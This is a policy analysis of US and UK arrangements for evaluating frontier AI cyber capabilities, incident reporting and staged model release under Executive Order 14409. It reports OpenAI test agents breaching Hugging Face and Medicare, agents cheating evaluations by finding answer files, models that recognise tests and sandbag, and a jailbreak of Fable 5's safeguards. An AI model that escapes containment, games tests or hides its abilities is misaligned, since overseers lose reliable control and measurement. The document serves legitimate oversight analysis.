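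Trust is a bigger problem than technology. The law firm K&L Gates reports in *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) that, by 29 July, the administration had published no guidance on confidentiality or on how it would choose priorities. The firm advised companies to consider whether regulators might use what they submitted. A database of unrepaired flaws is also an attractive target for spies. Alex Stamos, the security chief at Corridor, a company that secures AI-written code, would rather the government rebuild CISA, which has lost staff and many of its industry partnerships.

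The White House said at the launch that Gold Eagle was already receiving and ranking flaws. A month later, Cybersecurity Dive still couldn't establish how much value it would create. Moussouris recommended measuring the baseline immediately, "or nobody will ever know if this helped". The time from a report to an installed fix, compared with the same figure before July, would be a much better measure than the number of reports received.

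### Warnings from the government

Agencies also need to share information with companies. In June 2026 the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that frontier AI could speed up cyberattacks and defence. DiMolfetta (2026) reported the warning in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*, along with the news that parts of the NSA could no longer use one of the most capable models.

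A public warning like this helps a hospital's security chief ask for a bigger budget. It's less useful to a developer, who wants to know which accounts belong to a hostile intelligence service. Agencies can't publish that without showing the service what they know, so to share it they need cleared staff at the company or a way to remove the secret parts. Executive Order 14409 lets agencies share their classified assessments of a model's cyber abilities with developers "as appropriate". The House's version of the annual defence bill would go further and require the government to maintain the ability to share threat indicators in real time, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*.

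### Two incidents in 2026

An AI agent is a model that carries out a task by itself over many steps, often with access to the internet. Two cases involving OpenAI's agents show how the reporting channels worked when the danger came from a developer's own systems.

Agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face publicly disclosed the breach on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. OpenAI traced the breach to them on 20 July, nine days after the attack began.

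The Australian case took much longer. The access to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, occurred on 18 June. OpenAI learned of it in August and told the government on 10 September, 84 days after it occurred. Depending on when in August OpenAI found out, 44 to 74 days passed before it knew and another 10 to 40 days before it told the government.

The next table applies three of the legal deadlines to both cases, counting from the day OpenAI found out.

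| Time allowed after discovery | Hugging Face, discovered 20 July | Medicare, if discovered 1 August | Medicare, if discovered 31 August |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72 hours (New York) | 23 July | 4 August | 3 September |
| 5 days (EU code, serious cybersecurity breach) | 25 July | 6 August | 5 September |
| 15 days (California) | 4 August | 16 August | 15 September |

A 72-hour rule would have brought the Medicare notice forward by 7 to 37 days. California's 15-day deadline might not have made it any earlier, since OpenAI would have met that deadline if it found out about the incident on or after 26 August.

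Even these gains depend on the laws applying, which is doubtful. New York's law wasn't in force. California's mostly covers incidents involving death, injury or a very large loss. The European code covers serious cybersecurity breaches, but it isn't clear that it applies to an incident in Australia. Under all three, reports go to regulators in California, New York or Brussels, who would then have had to decide whether to tell the Australian government. A duty to notify the owner of the affected system directly would have served Australia better.

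A reporting deadline that starts at discovery could not have shortened the longest part of the Medicare delay, the six to ten weeks before OpenAI knew. OpenAI would have had to monitor its agents' internet activity more closely to shorten that period. A deadline also would not have produced an earlier first warning about the Hugging Face incident, because that warning came from Hugging Face itself. It could, however, have given officials a date by which to expect the attacker's identity. Knowing the identity matters in incident response because only OpenAI could switch the agents off, although Hugging Face could block them from its own systems.

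### Private talks and complaints from Congress

As these incidents came to light, the administration was privately settling its plans for dealing with developers. It announced on 3 August that its testing framework was final. The next day, officials briefed a handful of invited companies on the framework and said it would not be published. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns*, which relied on people familiar with the meeting, added that companies that were not there might not volunteer their models because they knew too little about the terms. OpenAI reported two more security breaches hours after the meeting ended.

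Some of this secrecy is reasonable, because a published cyber threshold could show attackers which abilities the government fears most. But the rules on who may see a company's submission, or what an agency may do with it, contain no attack methods. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime", although the order rules out mandatory licences. A company can't easily judge whether the arrangement amounts to licensing if it can't read the terms.

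Lawmakers attacked the administration's "ad-hoc" approach that week, and Tucker (2026), in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, reported that technology companies were pitching ideas to keep their federal contracts. The lawmakers' complaint was fair, but Congress could have replaced the improvised arrangements with a law and hadn't. House Speaker Mike Johnson promised "steady hands" but no legislation when AI executives visited the White House at the end of September, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026).

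Congress has also left the legal basis for voluntary sharing in doubt. It has extended the 2015 information-sharing act again, but only until 11 December 2026. An official told The Record that the Gold Eagle clearinghouse would be "fundamentally challenged" without the act (*Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*). The House has voted to extend the act through 2035 as part of the defence bill, and 35 business associations wrote to congressional leaders on 1 November in support. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reported that Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate homeland security committee, wants any long-term renewal to include a provision on speech. If the act lapses, companies can still send flaws to Gold Eagle, but without the act's protection from lawsuits.

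## Testing a model with government evaluators before release

Government evaluators test unreleased models to find dangers the developer has missed, or to measure ones it only suspects. Warnings and incident reports contain only what somebody already knows. Neither CAISI nor UK AISI can require a developer to hand over a model, so every evaluation starts with an agreement.

### The agreements

On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its August 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to reflect what MeriTalk called Trump administration priorities. The original 2024 agreements covered joint safety assessments and research into reducing risks, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. The current agreements let CAISI test a model before and after release and do other research. They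 also allow testing in classified environments.

NIST's announcement does not give a minimum period of access or mention any duty to wait for CAISI's results before releasing a model. It describes any product improvements as voluntary. Meta was not among the five developers.

NIST's count of more than 40 completed evaluations is hard to interpret too. It seems to include tests of models that were already on sale, so CAISI may have examined far fewer before release. NIST also does not explain what counts as one evaluation, which could be a set of chemistry questions or several weeks spent testing everything a model can do.

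CAISI brings in specialists through the TRAINS Taskforce to assess some test results. For example, if a model writes out a method for making a nerve agent, only a chemist who knows such weapons can judge whether the method would work.

### Access, with and without safeguards

For most tests the developer can run the model on its own computers and let evaluators send it questions, so the weights never leave the company. This doesn't work when the questions are secret, because the company's servers would receive them. Someone then has to install a copy of the model in a secure government facility, where the government has to protect the weights as well as the questions.

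Developers "frequently" give CAISI versions of their models with reduced or removed safeguards, according to NIST. Evaluators can ask such a version how to make a nerve agent. A thief who stole the weights would get little help making one from a model that gets the chemistry wrong. If the model gets it right, preventing misuse depends heavily on the safeguards, so evaluators need to find out how hard they are to defeat.

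| What evaluators test | What they learn | What they still don't know |
|---|---|---|
| The model without safeguards | What it could do for someone who stole the weights or got past the filters | How hard it is to get past the filters |
| The release version, with ordinary requests | How often it refuses harmful requests, and harmless ones | What a determined attacker could get from it |
| The release version, under attack by skilled testers | How much time and skill it takes to break the safeguards | Whether someone will invent a better attack |

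A high score in tests without safeguards doesn't mean the released product is dangerous. A very capable model behind good filters may give an ordinary criminal less help than a weaker model with poor ones. The score matters more if the developer plans to publish the weights, or if a foreign intelligence service is likely to steal them.

A model may be able to do more with better software tools or more computing power, so its test score doesn't show the limit of its abilities. The developer may also keep training the model after the evaluation, so the evaluators need to record exactly which version they tested.

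### Choosing and scoring the tests

The cheapest kind of test is a list of questions, such as DualChem, a set of chemistry questions from Scale AI and CAISI. Scale ran it on about 30 frontier models. FedScoop reported that they typically got about half of the questions right, and the best got about 67 per cent. Models usually answered a question even when they identified that it could be used for harm. Scale's researchers expected models to refuse more often when they rated the risk high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern.

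Scale keeps DualChem's data away from models, and NIST started a testbed in July that also uses data it has withheld, according to ExecutiveGov.

Tests of agents are harder to score than questions with answers an expert can mark, because an agent may take hundreds of steps and reach the right result in a bad way. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has studied agent evaluations, gave the Associated Press the example of an agent that books a flight. Earlier methods would check only whether the booking was correct and would miss a serious mistake along the way. He thinks evaluators need to look at every step.

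Some agents also cheat, for instance by finding the file that contains the answers. An evaluator who counts this as a success will overestimate the model's ability at the task. The security company Gray Swan (2026) measures how often models exploit weaknesses in a test in this way. The lowest rates, between 0.7 and 9.5 per cent, came from five recent Anthropic and OpenAI models. At 9.5 per cent, nearly one attempt in ten needs correcting, which is enough to change which of two models with similar scores ranks higher. Gray Swan does private evaluations for AI companies, though it pays for its public ones itself.

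Agents can break into real systems during cyber tests, as OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face in July, so evaluators have to make sure that agents can't reach those systems. In voluntary practices issued in October, NIST, the NSA and CISA recommend watching for unexpected activity, shutting it down, and confirming that containment works before agents resume.

Evaluators have not settled on a standard method for this testing. CAISI has asked for public comments on draft practices for automated tests (Edwards, 2026, *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*). A network of government bodies from ten countries, including Britain and the United States, has published a list of agreed practices and the questions its members still consider open (NIST, *International Consensus and Open Questions on Best Practices for Automated AI Evaluations*).

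### Why some tests need secrets

Anthropic couldn't lawfully check Claude's answers about nuclear weapon design on its own, so it worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department responsible for American nuclear weapons. In August 2025 they announced a classifier, a program that automatically separates worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about power stations, medicine or policy, much as a spam filter sorts email.

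NNSA staff first spent a year trying to get dangerous nuclear information out of Claude in a secure environment. They then wrote a list of warning signs at a classification level that let them share it with Anthropic without revealing the agency's other secrets. Anthropic staff used the list to build the classifier.

Anthropic also had information to protect, since it didn't want to give its users' conversations to a nuclear weapons agency. Instead, it used the NNSA's example prompts to generate more than 300 artificial ones, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. Anthropic ran them through the classifier, and the NNSA checked whether the scores matched the correct labels. Anthropic then made changes and repeated the process.

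In preliminary tests on synthetic prompts, the classifier flagged 94.8 per cent of the concerning prompts and none of the harmless ones. It labelled 96.2 per cent of all prompts correctly.

The classifier raised no false alarms, so every error was a worrying prompt that it missed. These misses made up 3.8 per cent of all prompts and 5.2 per cent of the worrying ones, so about 73 per cent of the prompts must have been worrying (3.8 divided by 5.2). In a set of 300, that leaves only about 80 harmless prompts. Getting all 80 right is a good result, but it's statistically consistent with a false-alarm rate of up to about 4.5 per cent.

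In real use, nearly all conversations are harmless, so even a low false-alarm rate matters. If the classifier wrongly flagged 1 per cent of 100,000 harmless conversations, someone would have to deal with 1,000 false alarms, perhaps to find a handful of real cases.

The classifier did raise false alarms when Anthropic tried it on a share of Claude's traffic. Events in the Middle East had people talking about nuclear weapons, and the classifier flagged some conversations that were only about the news. Anthropic identified these as harmless with a second tool that summarises several flagged conversations together. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own testers, who didn't know it was running. Their conversations are better evidence than the artificial prompts, although the testers were deliberately writing worrying requests. Anthropic gave no detection or false-alarm rates for real traffic.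 The detection rate would be especially hard to measure because nobody sees the conversations the classifier misses.

The classifier is a safeguard, so it doesn't replace testing what Claude knows about weapons. Still, it is the clearest public example of secret testing that led to a usable product. Anthropic said it would share the approach with the Frontier Model Forum so other developers could build something similar with the NNSA.

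### British tests of Claude Mythos Preview

UK AISI publishes more detail about its cyber tests than CAISI does about most of its own. In April 2026, UK AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview.

One set of tests used capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. On expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025, Mythos succeeded 73 per cent of the time. These challenges mostly test one skill at a time, whereas a real attacker has to combine many.

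UK AISI built a cyber range, a simulated company network, called "The Last Ones". An attack on it takes 32 steps, from first looking around the network to taking it over completely. The institute estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and completing 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

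Mythos couldn't finish a second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an attack on industrial equipment. It got stuck in the office IT part of the range, so the result is only weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes the limits of its cyber range tests. The testers told Mythos to attack and gave it access to the network. Nobody was defending the network, some common security tools were missing, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos could attack at least small, weakly defended company networks once it had access to them. It couldn't say whether Mythos would succeed against a well-defended one.

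In May, UK AISI tested a newer version of Mythos. According to *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026), the model finished "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10, and did better than OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

### What ten attempts can show

Luck could explain a doubling from three successes to six when each result comes from only ten attempts. A model that succeeds 45 per cent of the time in the long run will sometimes succeed three times in ten attempts and sometimes six.

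An exact 95 per cent interval gives the range of long-run success rates that fit a result reasonably well. If a model succeeds in 3 of 10 attempts, the bottom of the interval is the success rate at which it would have a 2.5 per cent chance of three or more successes, and the top is the rate at which it would have the same chance of three or fewer.

| Version of Mythos | Completed attacks | Observed rate | Exact 95% interval |
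|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | 3 of 10 | 30% | 7–65% |
| May 2026 | 6 of 10 | 60% | 26–88% |

The intervals overlap a great deal, but that doesn't rule out a real difference, so it's better to compare the two results directly. Fisher's exact test is a standard method for small samples. If both versions were equally good and 9 of the 20 attempts succeeded, it gives about a 37 per cent chance of a gap of at least three successes between them, in either direction, so these ten runs of each version can't establish an improvement.

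UK AISI would need a little over 40 attempts with each version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true rise in the success rate from 30 to 60 per cent. In April it allowed up to 100 million tokens (pieces of text, usually shorter than a word) for each attempt. Forty attempts with each version could use up to 8 billion tokens on a single range.

The "Cooling Tower" results make a real improvement more likely. If the April version also had ten attempts at that range and failed them all, a combined difference across both ranges as large as the one observed would occur by chance about 7 per cent of the time. This is suggestive only if both versions had the same tools and token budget. In April, Mythos's performance was still improving when it reached the 100-million-token limit, so a bigger budget alone could produce more successes.

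The trend across many models is stronger evidence that AI is getting better at cyberattacks. In November 2025 UK AISI estimated that cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months, and by February it had cut that estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster trend, though The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* notes that this could be a one-time jump.

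The April result was already enough to give a government reason to worry. One completed attack proves that the model can carry out the attack, and an attacker can try again after a failure. Even if the true success rate were at the bottom of the interval, about 7 per cent, ten independent attempts would give an attacker roughly even odds of at least one success. The attacker's odds would be worse on a defended network, since the first failure might alert someone.

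### Feedback and retesting

Evaluators then tell the developer what they found. A useful report includes the exact model version, the prompts or tools involved, how often the problem occurred, and how serious the specialists think it is. The developer may retrain the model, restrict who can use it, add a filter, or decide the risk is acceptable.

A retest should include new questions as well as the old ones. If a developer trains its model to refuse the 50 prompts in a report, the model will do very well when those prompts are run again, but it may still answer reworded versions. Evaluators also need to check that the fix hasn't made the model refuse legitimate requests.

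Outsiders cannot easily tell how often feedback leads to changes. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, examined 449 evaluation reports from government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations and identified 179 findings of significant risk. For 154 of these (86 per cent), the company had published no specific and proportionate response that it attributed to the finding.

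Companies may still have acted on some of that 86 per cent of findings, by fixing a flaw quietly or including the fix in a larger update without crediting anyone. Confidential feedback to a developer before release is especially unlikely to leave a public trace, so outsiders can't check NIST's statement that the CAISI agreements support voluntary improvements. As with the Forum's shared warnings, it would help to publish a simple count, here of the findings that led to a change and the changes that held up in a retest.

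### Time, staff and computing power

Developers want to release quickly, but good tests take time. Evaluators have to connect the model to their tools, run the tests, read the records and discuss the results, and the developer then needs time to fix what they found. A month is a short time for all of this. If evaluators discover a serious problem in the last week, they probably won't have time to retest the model properly.

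CAISI has little money for this and no permanent director. Arvind Raman became its acting director in July, only weeks after becoming head of NIST, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Jessica Ji, the Georgetown analyst who described CAISI's shortage of staff and computing power, told Gold that the agreements could help by giving it more resources. That would also make the evaluators more dependent on the companies whose models they test.

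The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes bringing federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, into the classified assessments under Executive Order 14409. These centres already have secure facilities and technical staff, and they don't depend on developers for money because their agreements with the government restrict outside work. The federation accepts that adding another assessor would take extra time and resources, but considers this manageable.

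Outside testing companies could also do some of the work. In the Associated Press report, Logan Koepke of the non-profit Upturn asked what role is left for government testing if companies set up their own evaluations or hire someone else. The nuclear classifier shows one such role, since no outside firm could have written the NNSA's list. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, similarly argues that outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. His point about clearances is stronger than his point about capacity, because CAISI lacks capacity too.

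Gottheimer and the Republican Mike Lawler introduced a bill on 10 November that would make reviews mandatory. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, developers would have to give the NSA access to certain powerful models before release, along with information about their training, safety tests and release plans. The NSA would have 30 days for its review, which could be extended by another 30, and the developer would generally have to follow its recommendations. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead with the release.

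A mandatory review would stop developers from opting out. A deadline would protect them from indefinite delays, but if the agency had too few evaluators, the most complicated models might pass by default because time ran out before their reviews were finished.

### Models that recognise tests

A capable model may detect signs that it is being tested, such as a network with no employees on it or a task that ends with finding a hidden flag. If it then behaves more carefully, evaluators will underestimate how much trouble it causes in ordinary use. A model might also do badly on purpose in a test of dangerous abilities, which researchers call sandbagging.

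A model's ability to recognise that it is being tested affects some results more than others. Mythos completed a 32-step attack, which shows it was able to, whether or not it recognised the range as artificial. A failed attack is harder to interpret, because the model may have been unable to continue or may have held back. Tests of whether an agent respects its limits are the most vulnerable, because an agent that behaves well only when observed could pass them.

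Cheating is a separate problem from sandbagging, although the two can look similar in a list of scores. A model seems more capable than it is if it finds the answer file, and less capable if it sandbags. Reading the full record helps with both, but deliberate failure may still be hard to tell from a real lack of ability.

Evaluators can make their tests more realistic. UK AISI plans to add active monitoring and real-time incident response to its cyber ranges, mainly because undefended networks have become too easy for models. This should also make the ranges look more like real networks. The CAISI agreements allow testing after release, so evaluators could also compare a model's behaviour in the laboratory with its behaviour when customers use it, though they would need the developer's records to do that well.

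### Private results and confidential testing

In June 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while agencies implemented Executive Order 14409. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* noted that the Journal's report relied on unnamed sources. On 30 June, Republican senator Ted Budd wrote to the National Cyber Director and the White House science adviser to ask that CAISI resume publication. His office's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026) emphasises CAISI's work on the risks of Chinese models, so he wasn't objecting to the administration's aims.

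There are good reasons to keep part of an evaluation private. Publishing a working attack would help criminals, describing an unreleased model would help competitors, and developers may offer less access if they expect embarrassing headlines. But none of these reasons requires keeping the whole evaluation secret. UK AISI published how many attempts Mythos made, how many succeeded and what the test range lacked, without publishing instructions for an attack. Outsiders could then work out how uncertain the results were. They can't do this for an unpublished CAISI evaluation, and a hospital choosing a model can't learn anything from it.

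CAISI is also working on a technical way to test models rigorously when the model, the data or the test questions have to stay confidential, according to NIST's *Announcement* (2026). In March 2026 it signed a research agreement for this work with OpenMined, a non-profit that develops software for computing across organisations. OpenMined's software, PySyft, lets a researcher send a calculation to data that stays with its owner. The owner can approve the calculation and return only the result.

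This method could suit a case like the nuclear one, where the NNSA couldn't reveal its secrets and Anthropic wouldn't reveal its users' conversations. If it worked, the two organizations might be able to measure the classifier's false-alarm rate on real traffic instead of artificial prompts. Someone would still have to verify that the company was running the right model and that the result didn't reveal the secret questions. The examples in NIST's announcement are about measuring AI's effects on workers and productivity, so tests involving weapons may have to wait.

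## Deciding who gets a powerful model first

If evaluators find that a new model can break into company networks and the developer releases it to everybody at once, attackers get it as soon as defenders do. The defenders then have more to do, because they must fix every serious hole while an attacker needs only one. Giving the model to software makers, banks and power companies first gives them a chance to repair some of the holes before attackers have it. Somebody has to decide which models need a staged release, who gets them first and how long everyone else waits. Section 3 of Executive Order 14409 gives American officials a say in the first two decisions, if the developer agrees to take part.

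### Section 3, clause by clause

The order gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days, until 1 August 2026, to build the scheme. They had to consult the National Cyber Director, the White House science adviser and NIST.

Clause (a) requires the agencies to develop "a classified benchmarking process" for advanced cyber capabilities, and a threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Only cyber capabilities count, so a model that could help design a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would stay below the threshold.

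The NSA's director makes the determination. He must consult the National Cyber Director, the science adviser, the head of CISA and, where appropriate, other Pentagon officials, but he doesn't need their agreement. The phrase "such a determination" directly follows the passage on setting the threshold, so it could refer to the threshold, to a ruling on a particular model, or to both. IAPS, an AI policy think tank, reads it as referring to rulings on models. The Federation of American Scientists thinks the director both sets the threshold and rules on models.

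Clause (b) lists what a developer may do:

- It may ask the government whether a model under development is a covered one. The order gives the NSA no power to test a model if the developer doesn't ask.
- It may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
- It may choose those partners together with the government, to promote "secure innovation" and better protect critical infrastructure.

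CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* describes the 30 days as the period before a model's release. Under the order's text, the 30 days end earlier, when the trusted partners receive the model, and the order does not set how long they may have it before others do.

Government access is subject to terms on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property. But under section 5 of the White House order, nobody can enforce it against the government in court. A developer whose secrets leaked could sue only under a separate contract or another law.

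The order has no criteria for choosing partners and no procedure for when officials and the developer disagree. Since the developer owns the model, it can presumably refuse a partner that officials suggest. It's less clear whether the developer could add one over their objection. Section 2 comes closest to describing who should benefit. It directs CISA to help agencies, states, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models "where appropriate". A rural hospital with one IT technician probably couldn't do much with such a model, so the companies that write the hospital's software may be more useful partners.

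Under clause (c), nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing a model.

### A sample calendar

In this example, a developer wants its partners to have a new model on 1 March 2027. The 30-day interval below is the maximum under the order, and the other intervals are guesses.

| Date | Step | Time limit in the order |
|---|---|---|
| 4 January | The developer contacts officials and asks whether the model is a covered one | None |
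| 4–29 January | The NSA runs its secret tests; the director consults the other officials and finds that the model meets the threshold | None |
| 30 January | The government's access period begins | At most 30 days before partners get the model |
| February | Officials examine the model; they and the developer choose partners | The same 30 days |
| 1 March | Partners receive the model and start looking for flaws | None |
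| 15 March | The developer releases the model to the public | None |

The whole process takes ten weeks. The NSA needs some access to a model to score it, so officials would be using this model before the 30 days began, unless the agencies count the scoring as part of that period.

The partners' stage could realistically last about two weeks. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group first and waited 12 days for the administration to approve a broad launch. But two weeks is a short time for repairs, because many organisations are slow to install even critical fixes. The order doesn't set the length of the partners' stage, which matters more to defenders than the 30 days.

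### From 90 days to 30

Trump called off the planned 21 May signing of his AI executive order. The draft gave the government 90 days of access to frontier models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Developers wanted 14 days, and Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the investor David Sacks reportedly telephoned Trump before he withdrew the draft. Tech Jack Solutions gives this account second-hand, crediting CBS and Axios, and notes that the White House has not confirmed it.

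An early draft would also have made the review mandatory. Accounts differ on whether the May version still required it. If the review was already voluntary by then, as the leaked text suggests, the shorter window was the main concession.

In the sample calendar, a 90-day window would move the public release from mid-March to mid-May. At the pace UK AISI has measured for cyber abilities, a model released two months later could lose much of its lead over its rivals. Defenders would lose some of the benefit too, because no partner would have the model until the 90 days had passed.

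### The framework of August 2026

The administration met its 1 August deadline. The benchmarks and thresholds are classified, but the framework that tells companies how to take part is not (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). An official told Axios that the administration wouldn't necessarily publish something just because it was unclassified, according to the Croatian news site tportal (*Bijela kuća dovršila okvir za nadzor najnaprednijeg AI-ja*).

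Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI commented on a draft. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* cites people familiar with the plans, who said that those companies and Meta had not seen the details before officials briefed them on 4 August. Both accounts could be true if the final text differed from the draft.

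What outsiders know of the contents comes from unnamed people who spoke to Axios:

- A covered model is closed-source, has "state-of-the-art" capabilities and presents a national security risk. The framework defines neither of the last two terms clearly.
- Officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible.
- Officials from various parts of the administration take part in the review, rather than a single agency.
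- During the 30 days the model sits in a high-security environment, with detailed logs of who uses it and limits on employees' access.

It isn't clear how the reported definition fits with the order's threshold, which covers only cyber abilities. Asking for nearly finished models gives officials the version customers will get, but it leaves the developer little time to change anything. It also means a company may already have used the model internally for months. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, takes the limit on employees' access to mean the developer's own staff. If she's right, a company would have to restrict its own use of its best model for up to a month. That would be a burden, but it would also be a safeguard, given that an unreleased model was involved in the attack on Hugging Face.

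The framework leaves out open-weight models, which anyone can download, and expressly avoids restricting them after release. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy told Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that it "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen", two leading Chinese models. He has a point, since a Chinese developer is very unlikely to volunteer its model to the NSA. An American open-weight developer might, but the exclusion applies to it too. Nolan reports that such companies are divided. The exclusion spares them a review, but customers may come to prefer closed models that look "government-approved".

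The exclusion also limits what early access can achieve. Based on UK AISI's measurements, defenders who get a closed model early have perhaps half a year before attackers can download a similar model and remove any safeguards it has.

Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, said on 27 August that the agency wanted "access to all the models" on the market, which is a much broader ambition. He wouldn't confirm whether any developer had let the agency use an unreleased model, according to ExecutiveGov's *Tim Kosiba*, and gave no sign of whether the August arrangement was running. The NSA can download open-weight models like anyone else, so his wish matters mainly for closed ones. He was talking about tools for the agency's own work as well as models to test. A developer that hands over a model for a 30-day review will want to know that the NSA can't use it for anything else, and the terms that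 would settle this are in the unpublished framework.

### Three staged releases

| Model | Who decided | Ground | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Anthropic | Misuse could have severe consequences for the economy and national security | Selected organisations |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | The Commerce Department, after launch | A way around the safeguards on Fable's hacking abilities | Nobody outside Anthropic at first, then some US organisations, then Fable's customers again |
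| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | OpenAI | The model reached the top cyber level in OpenAI's own safety framework | Customers, with the advanced cyber functions reserved for a small group |

Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in the main operating systems and web browsers. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, which it later expanded, Anthropic gave the model to organisations that could strengthen their defences. The company estimated that comparable tools could be widely available within six to 24 months, according to The Decoder's *US Cyber Command races to deploy AI on top-secret networks*, so it was trying to give defenders time to prepare. Anthropic chose its own partners, and the executive order did not yet exist.

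Fable 5 was the public version of the more powerful Mythos 5. On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the government sent Anthropic an export control directive. The directive barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from using either model (Anthropic, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026). Mitchell's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5 access* (2026) reports that the company couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all customers.

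The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, which it considered narrow. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* quotes an official who gave Axios a broader reason, saying the model should stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences. The administration had already tried and failed to persuade Anthropic to pause the release. Anthropic had likewise held back Mythos Preview in April to give defenders more time, but this time the decision came after launch, when customers were already using the models.

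The restrictions also affected some of the defenders. DiMolfetta reported that parts of the NSA had lost access to Mythos 5 by 24 June, after the White House imposed limits. That is hard to reconcile with the aim of strengthening the government's defences first. Anthropic and the Pentagon were also in a separate dispute over permitted uses at the time, so it is difficult for outsiders to tell how much the restrictions were about security.

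Some American organisations regained access to Mythos 5 early, under a separate government approval. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after the directive. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests, according to Fortune (2026). By "alignment" he could have meant the jailbreak or something much broader.

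With Astra, OpenAI held back particular functions instead of the whole model. *Path to Astra* (September 2026) described it as OpenAI's first model at the "Critical" cyber level. Two days later, OpenAI began the rollout with a limited set of organisations and planned to add paying ChatGPT users within days. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and only a small group of testers gets the full abilities. This approach disrupts customers much less than a suspension, but it works only if the safeguards are hard to get around, and a jailbreak led the government to suspend Fable. Kosiba's refusal to discuss unreleased models came a week before the rollout, so it's unclear whether Astra went through the August framework.

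### Allied governments

The order doesn't restrict trusted partners to Americans, and the "critical infrastructure" they are supposed to protect could be in London or Tokyo. The people who spoke to Axios for *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) were unsure whether any foreign government qualifies under the framework. The European Union declined to comment and Britain didn't reply.

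In October, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, raised the more serious possibility that the framework might stop developers from sharing models with foreign governments at all. That would threaten arrangements that already work. Britain, for example, gets early access by dealing directly with the developers. UK AISI tested Mythos Preview in April, when few organisations had it, and Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in July. In September, The Next Web reported that UK AISI had also tested a pre-release version of Astra with OpenAI's cyber filters off.

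That access depends on the US government's permission. The June directive applied to "any foreign national", with no exception for allies, and took effect within hours. There's a security argument for limiting the number of partners, since each one is another place from which someone could steal access. But British and American banks run much of the same software. If only American banks can use the model to look for flaws, British banks may keep running code that attackers will soon be able to search with their own models.

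A foreign developer that wanted to take part, such as a company in Paris or Seoul, would have to submit its model to an American signals intelligence agency for secret tests. Ropes & Gray expects this to raise security concerns in the developer's home country and thinks it could drive the American and foreign AI industries apart.

### Who checks the NSA's decision

The Federation of American Scientists objects that the NSA both writes the standard and applies it, so no qualified outsider can catch a mistake. There are also no established criteria for a trusted partner, so no one can properly assess a company's claim to be one. Nolan quotes Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman co-sponsoring a bill on frontier AI, as arguing that AI governance "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned".

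The federation would keep the final decision with cleared agencies but add independent assessors from federally funded research centres. The procedure would resemble FedRAMP, the process for approving cloud services for federal use. NIST would consult the NSA and CISA, then publish criteria for trusted partners based on what an organisation does. One criterion might favour companies that maintain software used by many hospitals and can issue fixes quickly.

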